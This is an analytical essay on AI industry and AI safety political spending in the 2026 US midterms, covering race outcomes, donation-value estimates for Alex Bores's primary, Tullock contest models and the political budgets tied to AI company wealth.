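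### Party predicted the close races

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) listed the results the morning after the election. The table shows the competitive races between a Democrat and a Republican that had attracted AI money.

| Race | AI money | Winner | Did the AI money's side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for the Republican | Democrat | No |
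| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for the Republican | Democrat | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for the Republican | Democrat | No |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for the Republican | Democrat | No |
| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for the Republican | Democrat | No |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, for the Republican (in the primary) | Democrat | No |
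| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, for the Republican (in the primary); Guardrails Alliance, against the same candidate | Democrat | One side each |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, against the Republican | Democrat | Yes |

Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that Gage lists as an ally of Leading the Future. It spent a total of about $2 million on its four losing Senate candidates.

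White's list had twelve competitive races, including some with only crypto money. Democrats won all eleven in which they had a serious contender, so picking the Democrat each time would have predicted those results without any information about spending. In the twelfth, Nebraska, a Republican beat an independent.

Democrats gained across the country and took both chambers of Congress, winning at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) calls it the party's best result since Watergate by some measures, and says AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

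The smaller safety groups' results are less impressive than they look. All six candidates that Tomorrow Together opposed lost, and so did all five that Guardrails Alliance opposed. If each race had been an independent coin toss, the chance of all eleven losing would have been about 1 in 2,000. But a national swing pushes every race in the same direction, so a group that attacks Republicans in close races will do very well in a year when Republicans lose nearly all of them.

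The same problem affects Newsweek's finding that politicians friendly to AI lost. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans it listed as defeated were boosters. But suppose, for illustration, that 85% of all House Republicans were boosters. We would then expect about 13 of the 15 to be boosters even if supporting AI had no effect on votes. To show that supporting AI lost them votes, Newsweek would need to compare boosters with Republican sceptics in equally close districts.

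The spending could still have moved a few thousand votes in each of these races without changing a winner, or decided one race that nobody has identified. But neither camp could protect its Republican candidates from the swing.

### What each side says it won

Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reports. The industry got little of what it had paid for. It spent heavily to defeat Bores, but another supporter of regulation won the seat. In November it lost the contest it had spent the most on, and there was still no federal law overriding state AI rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

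But Public First's own record in contested races was mixed. It lost the New York primary despite outspending Leading the Future, and most of the Republicans either side backed in the closest races lost. Much of the industry's defeat came from a swing to the Democrats that Public First did little to cause. Hashim thinks the new Congress makes strong AI legislation much more likely, but safety donors would have got the same Congress even if they had spent nothing on the general election.

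*US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the midterms as a success for advocates of regulation. Hiscott and Hendrycks work with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that favours stronger safeguards. They say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the elections to Congress, because more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran as important to their vote than cited AI.

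Leading the Future said in July that it aimed to build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard it may have achieved more than its losses suggest, because many of the candidates it supported will sit in the next Congress. It is unclear whether its support made them more favourable to the industry, since it probably chose many of them because they already agreed with it.

Votes in 2027 could help show whether AI money influenced members of Congress. A researcher could compare members who received it with similar members who didn't, accounting for how each had voted before the money arrived. If the two groups vote alike on preemption and safety bills, the gifts to members in safe seats probably bought no votes, though they could still have bought meetings. Safety donors could also learn from the comparison, since Public First announced in July that it would spend $15 million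 on a dozen Republican members it considers friendly to safeguards.

### Does Anthropic count as industry?

Anthropic pays for the campaign to regulate AI and also sells AI. Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter limits on money in politics, includes both Anthropic and OpenAI in "Big AI" in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). It defines "Big AI" as a small group of companies, executives and investors who profit from AI and so have an interest in how governments regulate it. It says these donors have given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their funding.

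The totals depend heavily on which camp Anthropic is counted in. If the industry's $180 million includes all $40 million that Anthropic has given Public First Action, removing that money would reduce the industry's total to about $140 million. Moving it to the safety side would narrow the gap between the camps by $80 million.

Anthropic says it gives to Public First Action because of AI's dangers, such as misuse by criminals and loss of control, and it bars the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Public First Action could easily have funded its $10 million transfer to Jobs and Democracy PAC with money from other donors, because Anthropic had provided only $20 million of the more than $80 million the nonprofit had raised by June.

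A critic can accept that Anthropic believes its reasons and still worry about its interests. Rules on testing and reporting add little cost for a company that already does both, and may cost its competitors more. Leading the Future argues that regulation protects established companies in this way. But the rules would also bind Anthropic, and a company that only wanted to avoid regulation could have joined the other side or spent nothing.

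For a safety donor, what the money pays for probably matters more than who earned it. But Campaign Legal Center questions whether a handful of rich companies and individuals should have this much influence over elections. Its objection would apply even if every dollar went to good policies.

Sorting donors by employer doesn't work well either. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First PAC between April and June. Current and former OpenAI staff also helped fund Guardrails Alliance, which exists to oppose a network that OpenAI's president helped fund.

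## What is an extra dollar worth in a single election?

To work out what one more dollar would do in an election, a donor has to estimate how many votes it would move and how likely the race is to be close enough for those votes to decide it. A super PAC's win rate can't replace these estimates. Political scientists have studied how many votes spending moves for decades. Supporters of Alex Bores tried to estimate both quantities before the New York primary and published their calculations.

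### How many votes campaigns move

The most discouraging evidence comes from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017). Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, canvassing and adverts, and added nine new studies with a group that sends canvassers door to door. Contact in the last two months before a general election persuaded about 1 voter in 800 on their best estimate, and 1 in 175 on the most optimistic reading. The average effect in the nine new studies was zero.

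This result can't be due to opposing campaigns cancelling each other out. In most of these studies, researchers or campaigns chose at random which voters to contact, so a rival's adverts would have reached the voters they contacted and those they didn't equally.

Earlier contact sometimes worked, but the effect faded. Gerber and co-authors (2011) randomised television adverts in a race for governor, months before the vote. Support for the candidate immediately rose by 5.4 percentage points. Later, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero.

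Kalla and Broockman had few studies of television to draw on. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw filled much of that gap with data on more than 4,500 general election races from 2000 to 2018. They compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a television market's border, where similar voters see different adverts. Airing 100 more adverts than an opponent added about 0.02 percentage points to a presidential candidate's vote share, 0.08 points in a House race and 0.35 points in a race for state treasurer. They estimated that an extra vote cost about $365 in a presidential race, $200 in a Senate race and $125 in a race for governor. Vavreck said in The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work* that the effects are small and fade quickly, but that "small does not mean inconsequential" in a close race.

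These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the television study, an enormous change in the balance of adverts moved House results by only about 0.9 points. Kalla and Broockman's range for late contact in general elections runs up to about 0.6 points. An effect of a few tenths of a point would make little difference to most campaigns but could decide a nearly tied race.

### Why primaries may respond more

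Primary voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates, so an advert may give them a reason to pick one. Voters also know little about most candidates for offices below the presidency. In surveys that Sides and his co-authors used, nearly half of respondents couldn't place House candidates on a scale from liberal to conservative.

The direct evidence on primaries is weaker than the theory. Kalla and Broockman report an average effect of 4.5 points and call it clear, but the average is based on only seven estimates and has a 95% range of −1.4 to 10.4. The two most precise estimates are 0.4 and 1.4 points. Their evidence is stronger for ballot measures, which also lack party labels. The average effect there is 3.2 points, with a range well above zero.

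Tom Smith, who volunteered for Bores, gives a more dramatic example from Iowa's 2026 Democratic Senate primary. Josh Turek trailed by about 15 points in the polls when a super PAC spent about $10 million supporting him, and he won by about 25 points. If the adverts caused the whole swing, each net vote cost about $130. Smith prefers an estimate of $200, to allow for other causes. But he picked this race because the polls moved so much, and estimates from a single striking case are usually too optimistic. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the adverts' effect from that of everything else that happened.

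### Neyman's estimate for Alex Bores

Eric Neyman organised a working group to rank political donations by their effect on the long-term future. On October 20, 2025, the day Bores announced his campaign, Neyman published an estimate of what a donation would do. He thought Bores had a 20% chance of winning. The calculation went as follows:

1. **A narrow loss.** Extra votes change the result only if Bores would otherwise lose by a small margin. In Neyman's simplest model, the gap between the top two candidates was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 points. That gives a 1 in 30 chance of a gap under 1 point. Bores had a two-thirds chance of being in the top two, and half the time he would be the one behind, so the chance of a loss by under 1 point was 1 in 90. A more detailed model raised this to 1.45%. With about 90,000 voters, the chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes came to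 1.6%.
2. **The price of a vote.** Neyman assumed $100 per vote in a typical primary, mostly from figures that experts mention casually, and tripled it for Manhattan.
3. **The price of a better chance.** A thousand votes would then cost $300,000 and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 points, or about $190,000 per point.
4. **Early money.** A large first-day total helps a candidate win endorsements and discourage rivals. Neyman counted launch-day money as 2.5 times as valuable as money given in 2026, and other money given in 2025 as twice as valuable. The price on launch day fell to about $75,000 per point.
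5. **The opponents' response.** If Bores raised more, the industry's super PAC might spend more against him. Neyman took off 10% for this, which brought the price to about $85,000 on launch day and $105,000 for the rest of 2025.

A donor who gave the legal maximum of $7,000 on launch day would therefore have raised Bores's chance of winning by about 0.08 percentage points.

### Dickens's check

The following month Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the model using ranges for most inputs instead of single numbers.

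| Input | Neyman | Dickens |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per vote | $300 | Accepts $300, but with a middle range whose top is ten times its bottom |
| Turnout | 90,000 | Agrees |
| Gap between the top two | Anything from 0 to 30 points | Agrees |
| Chance that Bores is in the top two | 2 in 3 | Agrees |
| Chance that he is the one behind | 1 in 2 | Agrees |
| Discount for the opponents' response | 10% | Thinks it too low, but keeps a range centred on 10% |
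| Value of early money | 2 times (2.5 on launch day) | Accepts 2, with a middle range of 1.33 to 3 |
| Price of one point (50% range) | $40,000 to $170,000 on launch day | $36,000 to $380,000 |

The cost per vote is the most important input and has the weakest support. Dickens spent 15 minutes looking for research and found one estimate of $145, from congressional elections in the 1990s, and a mail experiment that implied an implausibly low cost. He thought another five to ten hours of reading would improve the model more than anything else.

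In considering how opponents would respond, he wrongly assumed that super PACs can't advertise directly for or against a candidate, which made their money look less dangerous. They can, and Leading the Future did, which strengthens his suspicion that a 10% discount was too low. But the $8 million the group spent against Bores doesn't prove that it was, because the discount should cover only the spending that Bores's own fundraising provoked, and Leading the Future may have planned to spend most of that money anyway.

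### The price rises

Neyman (2026) estimates in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* that by April 2026 a $3,500 donation would win Bores about five votes, down from about twelve in the original estimate. The donation would raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points. At that rate, a full percentage point would cost up to $350,000, about four times the launch-day price.

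Donations no longer helped Bores look strong early on, and far more money had entered the race than Neyman expected, which cut the value of a dollar by a factor of about 2.5. But the race had stayed close, which raised the value by about half. Neyman now gave Bores a 30% chance of winning. He thought Leading the Future's attacks had helped Bores, because journalists wrote favourably about a candidate AI billionaires were trying to stop.

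Shortly before the vote, Smith made a similar estimate of about four votes for $3,500. He and Neyman were supporting the same campaign and may have relied on the same people's judgement, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Smith also reports that about 2% of open-seat primaries end with a margin of 100 votes or fewer, leaving out three states with unusual rules. Neyman's simple model implies only about a 0.4% chance of a margin that small in the Manhattan race. Much of the difference is probably because many primaries have far fewer than 90,000 voters, but the comparison suggests that Neyman didn't exaggerate the chance of a close finish.

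### What one loss can show

Bores lost the primary 39% to 35%, with roughly 100,000 people voting, according to a reader's comment on *Coming Around To Political Donations* (Kaufman, 2026). At Neyman's April price of $700 per vote, closing that gap of about 4,000 votes would have cost about $2.8 million, so no individual's capped donation came close to changing the result.

The same reader worked out that AI groups had spent about $270 for every vote cast. This isn't the price of winning a vote, since the two sides' adverts partly offset each other. But Neyman's first price of $300 per net vote couldn't hold at this scale, because the $19 million that AI groups spent for Bores would then have bought 63,000 net votes, almost two-thirds of the turnout. Either the price rises steeply as more is spent on a race, or a dollar spent by a super PAC wins far fewer votes than a dollar spent by the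 candidate.

Bores's loss is weak evidence about anybody's forecast. Suppose a donor trusted two forecasters equally, and one gave Bores a 30% chance of winning while the other gave him 10%. A loss was 70% likely under the first forecast and 90% likely under the second, so it should raise the donor's confidence in the second forecaster from 50% to only 56%. Prediction markets gave Bores about a 41% chance in the final weeks, according to *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, and one loss is weak evidence against them too.

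The margin is slightly more informative. Neyman's simple model gave only a 13% chance of a gap of 4 points or less, so this race was closer than he had reason to expect. This is weak evidence, from a single race, that extra votes were worth more than he first assumed. The result doesn't show how much it costs to win a vote. To find out, a campaign would have to send adverts or mail to randomly chosen neighbourhoods and compare the vote counts.

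Smith predicted before the vote that many donors would feel cheated if Bores lost by 2,000 votes or more. He pointed out that their money would be equally wasted if Bores won comfortably. Kaufman drew a more useful lesson from donating to Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate who cared about preventing pandemics and lost. He concluded that lack of money wasn't why Flynn lost, and has since looked for candidates whom voters have already elected to an office, as they had Bores.

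### From a seat to a policy

Raising a candidate's chance of winning is worth something to a safety donor only if that candidate would change policy. Dickens left out the effect on policy, saying it was much harder to estimate. Neyman tried to include it in his original estimate, using his own judgement for every number. He expressed the result in terms of existential risk, the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

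He thought this risk would be 5 percentage points lower if the US government made generally wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones. He gave Congress 10% of the government's importance and guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI. He then doubled the answer, because Bores might later become a senator or join the cabinet:

5 points × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02 points, or 1 in 5,000.

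Given the launch-day figure, a $7,000 donation would lower the risk by about 1 in 6 million. That is a remarkable return for someone who accepts the inputs. But if each of the four inputs is double its true value, the benefit is 16 times smaller, and nobody has data that could rule this out.

Neyman's 2% should measure the difference between Bores and whoever would win instead. Since Lasher also favours regulation, that difference is mostly the value of a champion, meaning a member of Congress who puts AI safety first, understands the technical details and is willing to call in favours for it.

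Most of a champion's influence comes before the vote. Bores had persuaded the leaders of New York's legislature to bring the RAISE Act to the floor despite heavy lobbying by technology companies. Neyman thought that in Congress, Bores could add safety provisions to larger bills, sponsor major legislation once it was politically feasible, and direct money to AI safety through the annual budget. Neyman expected the budget route alone to produce about $50 million a year in extra funding for safety research. That is equivalent to a 5% chance each year of securing $1 billion, which seems optimistic for a new member.

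The value of a champion also depends on how many there are already. In October 2025 Neyman thought Bores might be the only member of Congress to put AI safety first. A year later members of both parties were sponsoring serious safety bills. An additional expert could still improve those bills, but they would have sponsors without him.

Donors who want a champion in Congress during a crisis have to spend the money in advance, as with other political connections. The winner of a June primary takes office the following January, so money for Bores could have put a champion in Congress for a crisis in 2027 or 2028, but not for the incidents of July 2026.

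Neyman compared the seat with training people for careers in AI policy. He guessed that $500,000 to $1 million produces one additional career. At launch-day prices, 100 percentage points of win probability cost $8.5 million, enough for about ten careers, and he thought Bores was worth substantially more than ten. That sum couldn't buy a certain win, because the price rises with spending. At April prices, the same calculation gives $35 million, or 35 to 70 careers, so the comparison favors Bores much less clearly.

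### Making an example of a candidate

Neyman thinks Leading the Future attacked Bores to warn other legislators, and didn't need to lower his chances of winning to do so. Bores was an underdog, so the group could take credit for his probable defeat even if its adverts had changed nothing.

The model was the crypto network Fairshake's campaign against Katie Porter, a Democrat, in California's 2024 Senate primary. Fairshake spent $10 million opposing her, and she lost. Smith believes that her defeat and those of other underdogs taught Congress to fear the network.

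Bores's supporters valued the race more highly for the same reason. People working on AI policy in Washington had told Neyman that advisers were warning members of Congress against pro-safety positions, for fear of Leading the Future. He thought a win for Bores would make the group look like a "paper tiger". If so, part of a donation's value lay in its effect on politicians outside the race.

A careful legislator would learn little from Bores's defeat about whether the attacks on him worked. Suppose the attacks either did nothing, leaving him a 40% chance of winning, or cut his chance to 30%. A legislator who initially thought these equally likely should become only slightly more confident that the attacks worked, moving from 50% to 54%. Neyman expected real legislators to overreact, and to draw very different lessons from a win by 1% and a loss by 1%. One reader of his update suggested publicising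 the evidence that the attacks had helped Bores. If legislators believed that evidence, publicising it would be a cheap way to weaken the threat of such attacks.

Legislators would have some reason to fear attack adverts even if the adverts changed no votes. Being the target of a multimillion-dollar attack is unpleasant, and a member who expects one has to spend more time raising money. A legislator with no strong views on AI could avoid both problems by working on another subject.

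The threat to each legislator should weaken as more of them take the same position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry group can afford to attack five members per election and that each attack lowers the target's chance of re-election by 5 points. If ten members back a safety bill, each has a 50% chance of becoming a target and loses 2.5 points on average. If 100 members back it, each loses only 0.25 points on average. A crisis that brings in dozens of sponsors would therefore reduce the danger to each, unless the group's budget grew just as fast. Money spent defending sponsors probably does the most good before such a crisis, when there are few of them.

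### How could anyone measure deterrence?

Counting safety bills before and after the New York primary wouldn't answer the question, because the break-in at Hugging Face became public just four weeks after the primary and could also have affected the number of bills.

Primary dates offer a better comparison, because states hold their primaries months apart. On June 23 some members of Congress had already won their party's nomination, while others still had a primary ahead. If Bores's defeat frightened legislators, the second group should have been slower than the first to support bills that Leading the Future opposed. The two groups should have behaved alike on AI bills that the industry didn't oppose, such as some on child safety. There may be too few members and too few weeks for a clear answer, but this comparison would at least separate fear of attack from general interest in AI.

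Researchers could also run an experiment like the one in which a campaign group asked congressional offices for meetings. An advocacy group could write to thousands of state legislators, asking them to sponsor a safety bill, and randomly assign each office one of three letters. The first would mention the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores, the second would mention the $19 million that AI groups spent supporting him, and the third would contain only the request. All the information would be true, though an advocate might hesitate to spread the industry's warning for a study.

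To learn about bills that legislators quietly dropped, researchers would have to promise staff anonymity and ask them about specific proposals instead of general fears. So far the public evidence is mainly what advocates have heard from colleagues in Washington. Until there is better evidence, a donor can value a race by the seat alone and treat any effect on other politicians as a possible bonus. For Bores, that would mean setting aside one of Neyman's main reasons for thinking the race had become more important.

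## What happens when both sides' budgets grow with AI?

Neyman took 10% off his estimate for Bores because the industry might respond to donations by spending more against Bores. For AI politics as a whole, the discount could be much larger. Many donors in both camps own shares in AI companies, so fast AI progress could make both camps richer. By the time a policy window opens, both might already be spending so much that another dollar makes little difference.

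### Tullock's contest

Gordon Tullock, the economist who wondered why American campaigns cost so little, also devised a model of rivals spending to win the same prize. According to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), he used it to study rent-seeking, which means spending money to get favours from government rather than to produce anything. In the model, if one side spends x and the other spends y, the first side's chance of winning is x / (x + y).

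In a simple model, political spending works like a raffle in which each dollar buys one ticket. Suppose safety donors spend $30 million on a bill and industry groups spend $100 million against it. The safety side holds 30 of every 130 tickets, so it has a 23% chance of winning. Another $1 million from the safety donors would raise that chance by 0.59 percentage points, and each further million would add a little less.

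If both sides triple their spending, the safety side's chance of winning stays at 23%, because Tullock's formula depends only on the ratio between the budgets, as *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) explains. But an extra $1 million would then add only 0.20 percentage points, a third of what it added before. *Inside the West Wing* (Langtry, 2022) points out that the two sides could have reached the same odds with tiny budgets, so the money is wasted from society's point of view. But neither side can safely cut back alone. If the industry tripled its budget and safety donors didn't, the safety side's chance would drop to 9%.

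If both budgets triple and the bill becomes three times as important, an extra dollar does the same amount of good as before. So in this basic contest, fast progress makes political spending more valuable only if the stakes grow faster than the budgets.

### Adding the public and the status quo

Tullock's formula leaves out two things that matter for a new safeguard. Most bills fail even if nobody spends against them, and voters can help a bill that has little money behind it. The extension below adds both. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate:

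P = (x + m) / (x + m + y + s)

P is the chance that the safeguard passes. The other four variables are in millions of dollars: x is safety spending, y is opposing spending, s is the pull of the status quo, and m is public support. So m = 150 means that public support helps the safeguard as much as $150 million of safety spending would.

Economists call terms like m and s head starts. Yu (2025), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, shows that they follow from a short list of assumptions, in response to the possible criticism that they are ad hoc. The assumptions include that spending more always improves a contestant's chance, and that moving money between two contestants doesn't change a third's chance. The proof needs at least three contestants, so it doesn't strictly cover a fight between two camps.

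One more dollar of safety money raises P by (y + s) / (x + m + y + s)², which is the chance that the safeguard fails divided by the total weight on both sides. An extra dollar is therefore worth less when the safeguard is already likely to pass or when the total weight is larger.

| Case | x | y | s | m | Chance of passing | Gain from another $1 million | Stakes needed to match quiet times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
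| Quiet times | 30 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 9% | 0.28 points | 1 |
| A window opens | 30 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 17% | 0.46 points | 0.6 times |
| The window is open and both budgets triple | 90 | 300 | 50 | 0 | 20% | 0.18 points | 1.5 times |
| The window is open and the public joins in, with the original budgets | 30 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 55% | 0.14 points | 2 times |

When a window opens and nothing else changes, an extra dollar adds about two-thirds more to the safeguard's chance of passing than it does in quiet times. People who recommend saving money for a crisis have this situation in mind. If both sides' budgets then triple, the safeguard is slightly more likely to pass than before, but an extra dollar adds less to its chance than in quiet times. That dollar would do as much good as in quiet times only if the safeguard mattered about 1.5 times as much.

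That may not be a demanding condition, because a safeguard that arrives in time matters more when dangerous models are close.

The safeguard has by far its best chance when the public joins in, but an extra dollar also adds least then. With the public involved, the safeguard would have a 50% chance even if safety donors spent nothing, so their whole $30 million adds less than 5 percentage points. A donor who judged the spending by whether the bill passed would wrongly conclude that it was most effective in this case. If the public joined in and both budgets tripled, the chance would be 41% and an extra $1 million would add 0.10 points. The stakes would then have to be 2.7 times as high for that $1 million to be worth as much as in quiet times.

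Earlier spending can have been worthwhile even if the next dollar would add little. Suppose the industry triples its budget during the window while safety donors stay at $30 million. The chance of passing falls to 8%. If safety donors spend another $60 million, it rises back to 20%. That is barely higher than the 17% they started with, but the extra money would have raised the chance by about 13 points.

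### How each side reacts to the other

The table fixes both budgets in advance, but each side can respond to the other. Suppose that winning is worth $400 million to the industry. In Tullock's basic contest, its most profitable budget depends on what safety donors spend:

| Safety donors spend | Industry's best budget |
|---|---|
| $25 million | $75 million |
| $100 million | $100 million |
| $225 million | $75 million |
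| $400 million | Nothing |

The industry needn't spend much to beat a weak opponent, and it gains little by spending heavily against one that will probably win. Its spending therefore rises and then falls as its opponent gets stronger, which Langtry describes as a standard implication of the model. The industry may respond to a growing safety budget by spending more for a while and then giving up.

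Public support also changes the industry's incentives. In quiet times, an extra $1 million of opposing money lowers the safeguard's chance of passing by 0.03 points, because the safeguard will probably fail anyway. When a policy window is open and the public supports the safeguard, the same $1 million lowers its chance by 0.17 points, about six times as much. The industry therefore has the most reason to raise more money when a safeguard looks likely to pass.

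When estimating a donation's value, a safety donor should subtract the effect of any opposing spending it provokes. In the extension, a donation backfires if each dollar provokes more than (1 − P) / P dollars from opponents. With an open window and the original budgets, that threshold is $5, so a donation is unlikely to backfire. When the public has joined in, the threshold is 83 cents.

Leicht's essay *The Flood*, about the political money that AI company employees may soon have, argues that opponents can cancel a concentrated effort with a fraction of the funds. If so, spending more on a bill that is already favoured to pass could lower its chances. Leicht would prefer that the money went through many separate groups with different politics, so that opponents can't organise against a single target. In 2026 the two main networks instead concentrated their money, putting $21.3 million, about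 42% of their primary spending, into the contest over Alex Bores, according to Sledge.

### What the model leaves out

The gains in the table are almost certainly too large. In Kang's study of energy policies, $3 million from supporters raised a policy's chance of becoming law by at most 0.05 points. In the extension, $3 million raises it by more than 0.8 points in quiet times. Only the comparisons between cases are useful, and even those could be wrong. In quiet times, the extension makes supporters' money more effective than opponents', whereas Kang estimated the opposite.

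The model also assumes that each side's influence grows in direct proportion to its budget. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* describes a version that raises each budget to some power before comparing them. If the power is 2, a side that spends $30 million against $100 million has an 8% chance of winning instead of 23%. If the power is one-half, it has a 35% chance. A poorer side would want to know which power is closer to the truth before entering a spending race.

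In the extension, tripling both budgets makes the status quo less important, because its pull stays fixed while each side's pull grows. Similarly, the contest in *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) may have no winner, but this becomes less likely as the contestants spend more. In a real legislature, though, an expensive fight might lead members to avoid the subject, which would strengthen the status quo.

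In the model, each side's money can only counter the other's, but real opponents also make deals. Langtry gives the example of President Obama's health care law, where the drug industry was willing to spend $150 million on adverts supporting the law and the administration dropped provisions that would have allowed cheaper imported medicines. An AI bill that combined safeguards with preemption might likewise lead the industry to spend some of its money supporting the safeguards, and a richer industry would be a more useful ally.

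The formula also treats the result as a win or a loss, although companies often prefer to weaken a bill, as they did with New York's RAISE Act. It counts money spent this year but leaves out relationships that donors paid for earlier. And it doesn't account for a single official who can block a bill no matter how much anyone spends.

### The industry's donors and lobbyists

Leading the Future depends on very few donors. Axios reported that Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave all of the $25 million that the group's main super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026. A group like this can grow quickly if one donor gets richer, or stop growing if one changes his mind.

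In the third quarter the group received nothing. Greg Brockman had dropped plans for a second $25 million gift, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). Jay Carney, who works for the investor Ron Conway, said that Conway regretted giving to the group. Hashim and Irwin reported that the group still had more than $20 million in cash, so it could have spent more. They blame political misjudgement, including a failure to foresee how angry OpenAI's staff would be.

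The donations stopped during months of rapid AI progress and serious incidents, when they should have increased if budgets grow with AI. But one bad quarter doesn't show that the industry has lost interest in politics, and Hashim and Irwin expect the remaining donors to regroup for 2028.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in total on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. These figures include Anthropic, which wants some kinds of regulation, so they overstate the growth in spending against regulation.

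Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told the Project On Government Oversight that the companies were spending so much because Americans were demanding regulation. He is an advocate, but his explanation fits the model, in which opponents of a safeguard gain more from each dollar as public support for it grows. Campaign Legal Center similarly argues that large corporations have long spent especially heavily when policymakers are about to make major decisions.

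The threat of regulation may therefore predict the industry's budget better than its wealth does. This is a problem for donors who are saving for a crisis, because a crisis that makes a safeguard more likely also gives companies a reason to lobby harder, even if their share prices haven't moved.

### Anthropic's listing

The largest potential source of new money on the safety side is stock in Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

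Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares, according to a pre-listing report by Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. In late October, that pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private price, according to Sataua (2026), *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. About three weeks later, the pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, an increase of more than $30 billion, although no founder had pledged more shares.

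Hardly any of this money is committed to politics yet, and the founders could give it all to medical research. Anthropic's prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and Canelakes notes that the founders haven't decided when to give, how much, or to whom.

Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, into a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises 50% above a set baseline. Of the pools of money linked to Anthropic, this one is the most explicitly tied to the company's growth, but none of its Anthropic equity may go to lobbying or political giving, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The fund might still free up other donors' money for political spending by taking over charitable projects they would otherwise have funded.

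About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for donating shares to charity. The company gives three shares for every one that longer-serving employees pledge, and matches newer employees one for one. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would bring about $53 billion in matching shares. Because these gifts are charitable, they can't fund election campaigns.

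Most of the shares can't be sold yet, because a lock-up stops existing shareholders from selling for a fixed period after a listing. For most Anthropic holders it lasts up to 180 days, until about mid-May 2027, and could end sooner after the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell some of their shares. Many employees can't even give most of their shares away until the spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). If a policy window opens when the new Congress meets in January, much of the safety side's new wealth won't be available to spend.

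### Rich donors, small gifts

A donor's political budget is their wealth multiplied by the fraction they are willing to spend on politics. Suppose a group of donors owns $100 billion of AI stock and spends 0.05% of it, or $50 million, on politics each year. If the stock doubles in value and nothing else changes, the budget doubles to $100 million. If the donors also become disillusioned and cut the fraction to 0.01%, the budget falls to $20 million, although they are twice as rich.

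The share has been tiny so far. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, July 2026). His shares were worth $14 billion before the listing, so this is like a person with $500,000 giving $36. Amodei and five other Anthropic employees together gave a little over $2.2 million, according to *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. They may give far more once they can sell their shares.

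Tom Brown, another Anthropic founder, has an estimated fortune of $15.5 billion. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, found only three gifts from Brown to federal candidates between 2016 and 2022, of $35, $250 and $2,900. In April 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration, Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving the legal maximum to several Republicans. The Wall Street Journal reported that the couple wanted to build relationships in Washington. People at AI companies may make political gifts for many reasons besides safeguards, so a donor estimating x in the model shouldn't count every gift.

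Shultz reports that Elon Musk, who also owns an AI business, gave at least $276 million to help Republicans in the midterms between July and mid-October. The money wasn't for a campaign about AI policy, but it shows that one willing person can spend about three and a half times what all the AI super PACs spent on federal races.

*OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) reports that the biggest political donors among OpenAI's staff gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him. A rise in OpenAI's value therefore enriches donors on both sides. A rise in Anthropic's value probably helps the safety side more, because the company's staff and executives have mostly given to that side.

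Much of the safety side's growth in 2026 had little to do with share prices. Axios reported that Public First Action raised $20 million in ten days around the New York primary, and that its organisers attributed this to anger at the industry's spending against candidates who favoured regulation. When Anthropic gave the group another $20 million in July, it cited how fast AI models were improving and argued that transparency rules were no longer enough. This suggests that fast progress can make donors more willing to spend, as well as richer.

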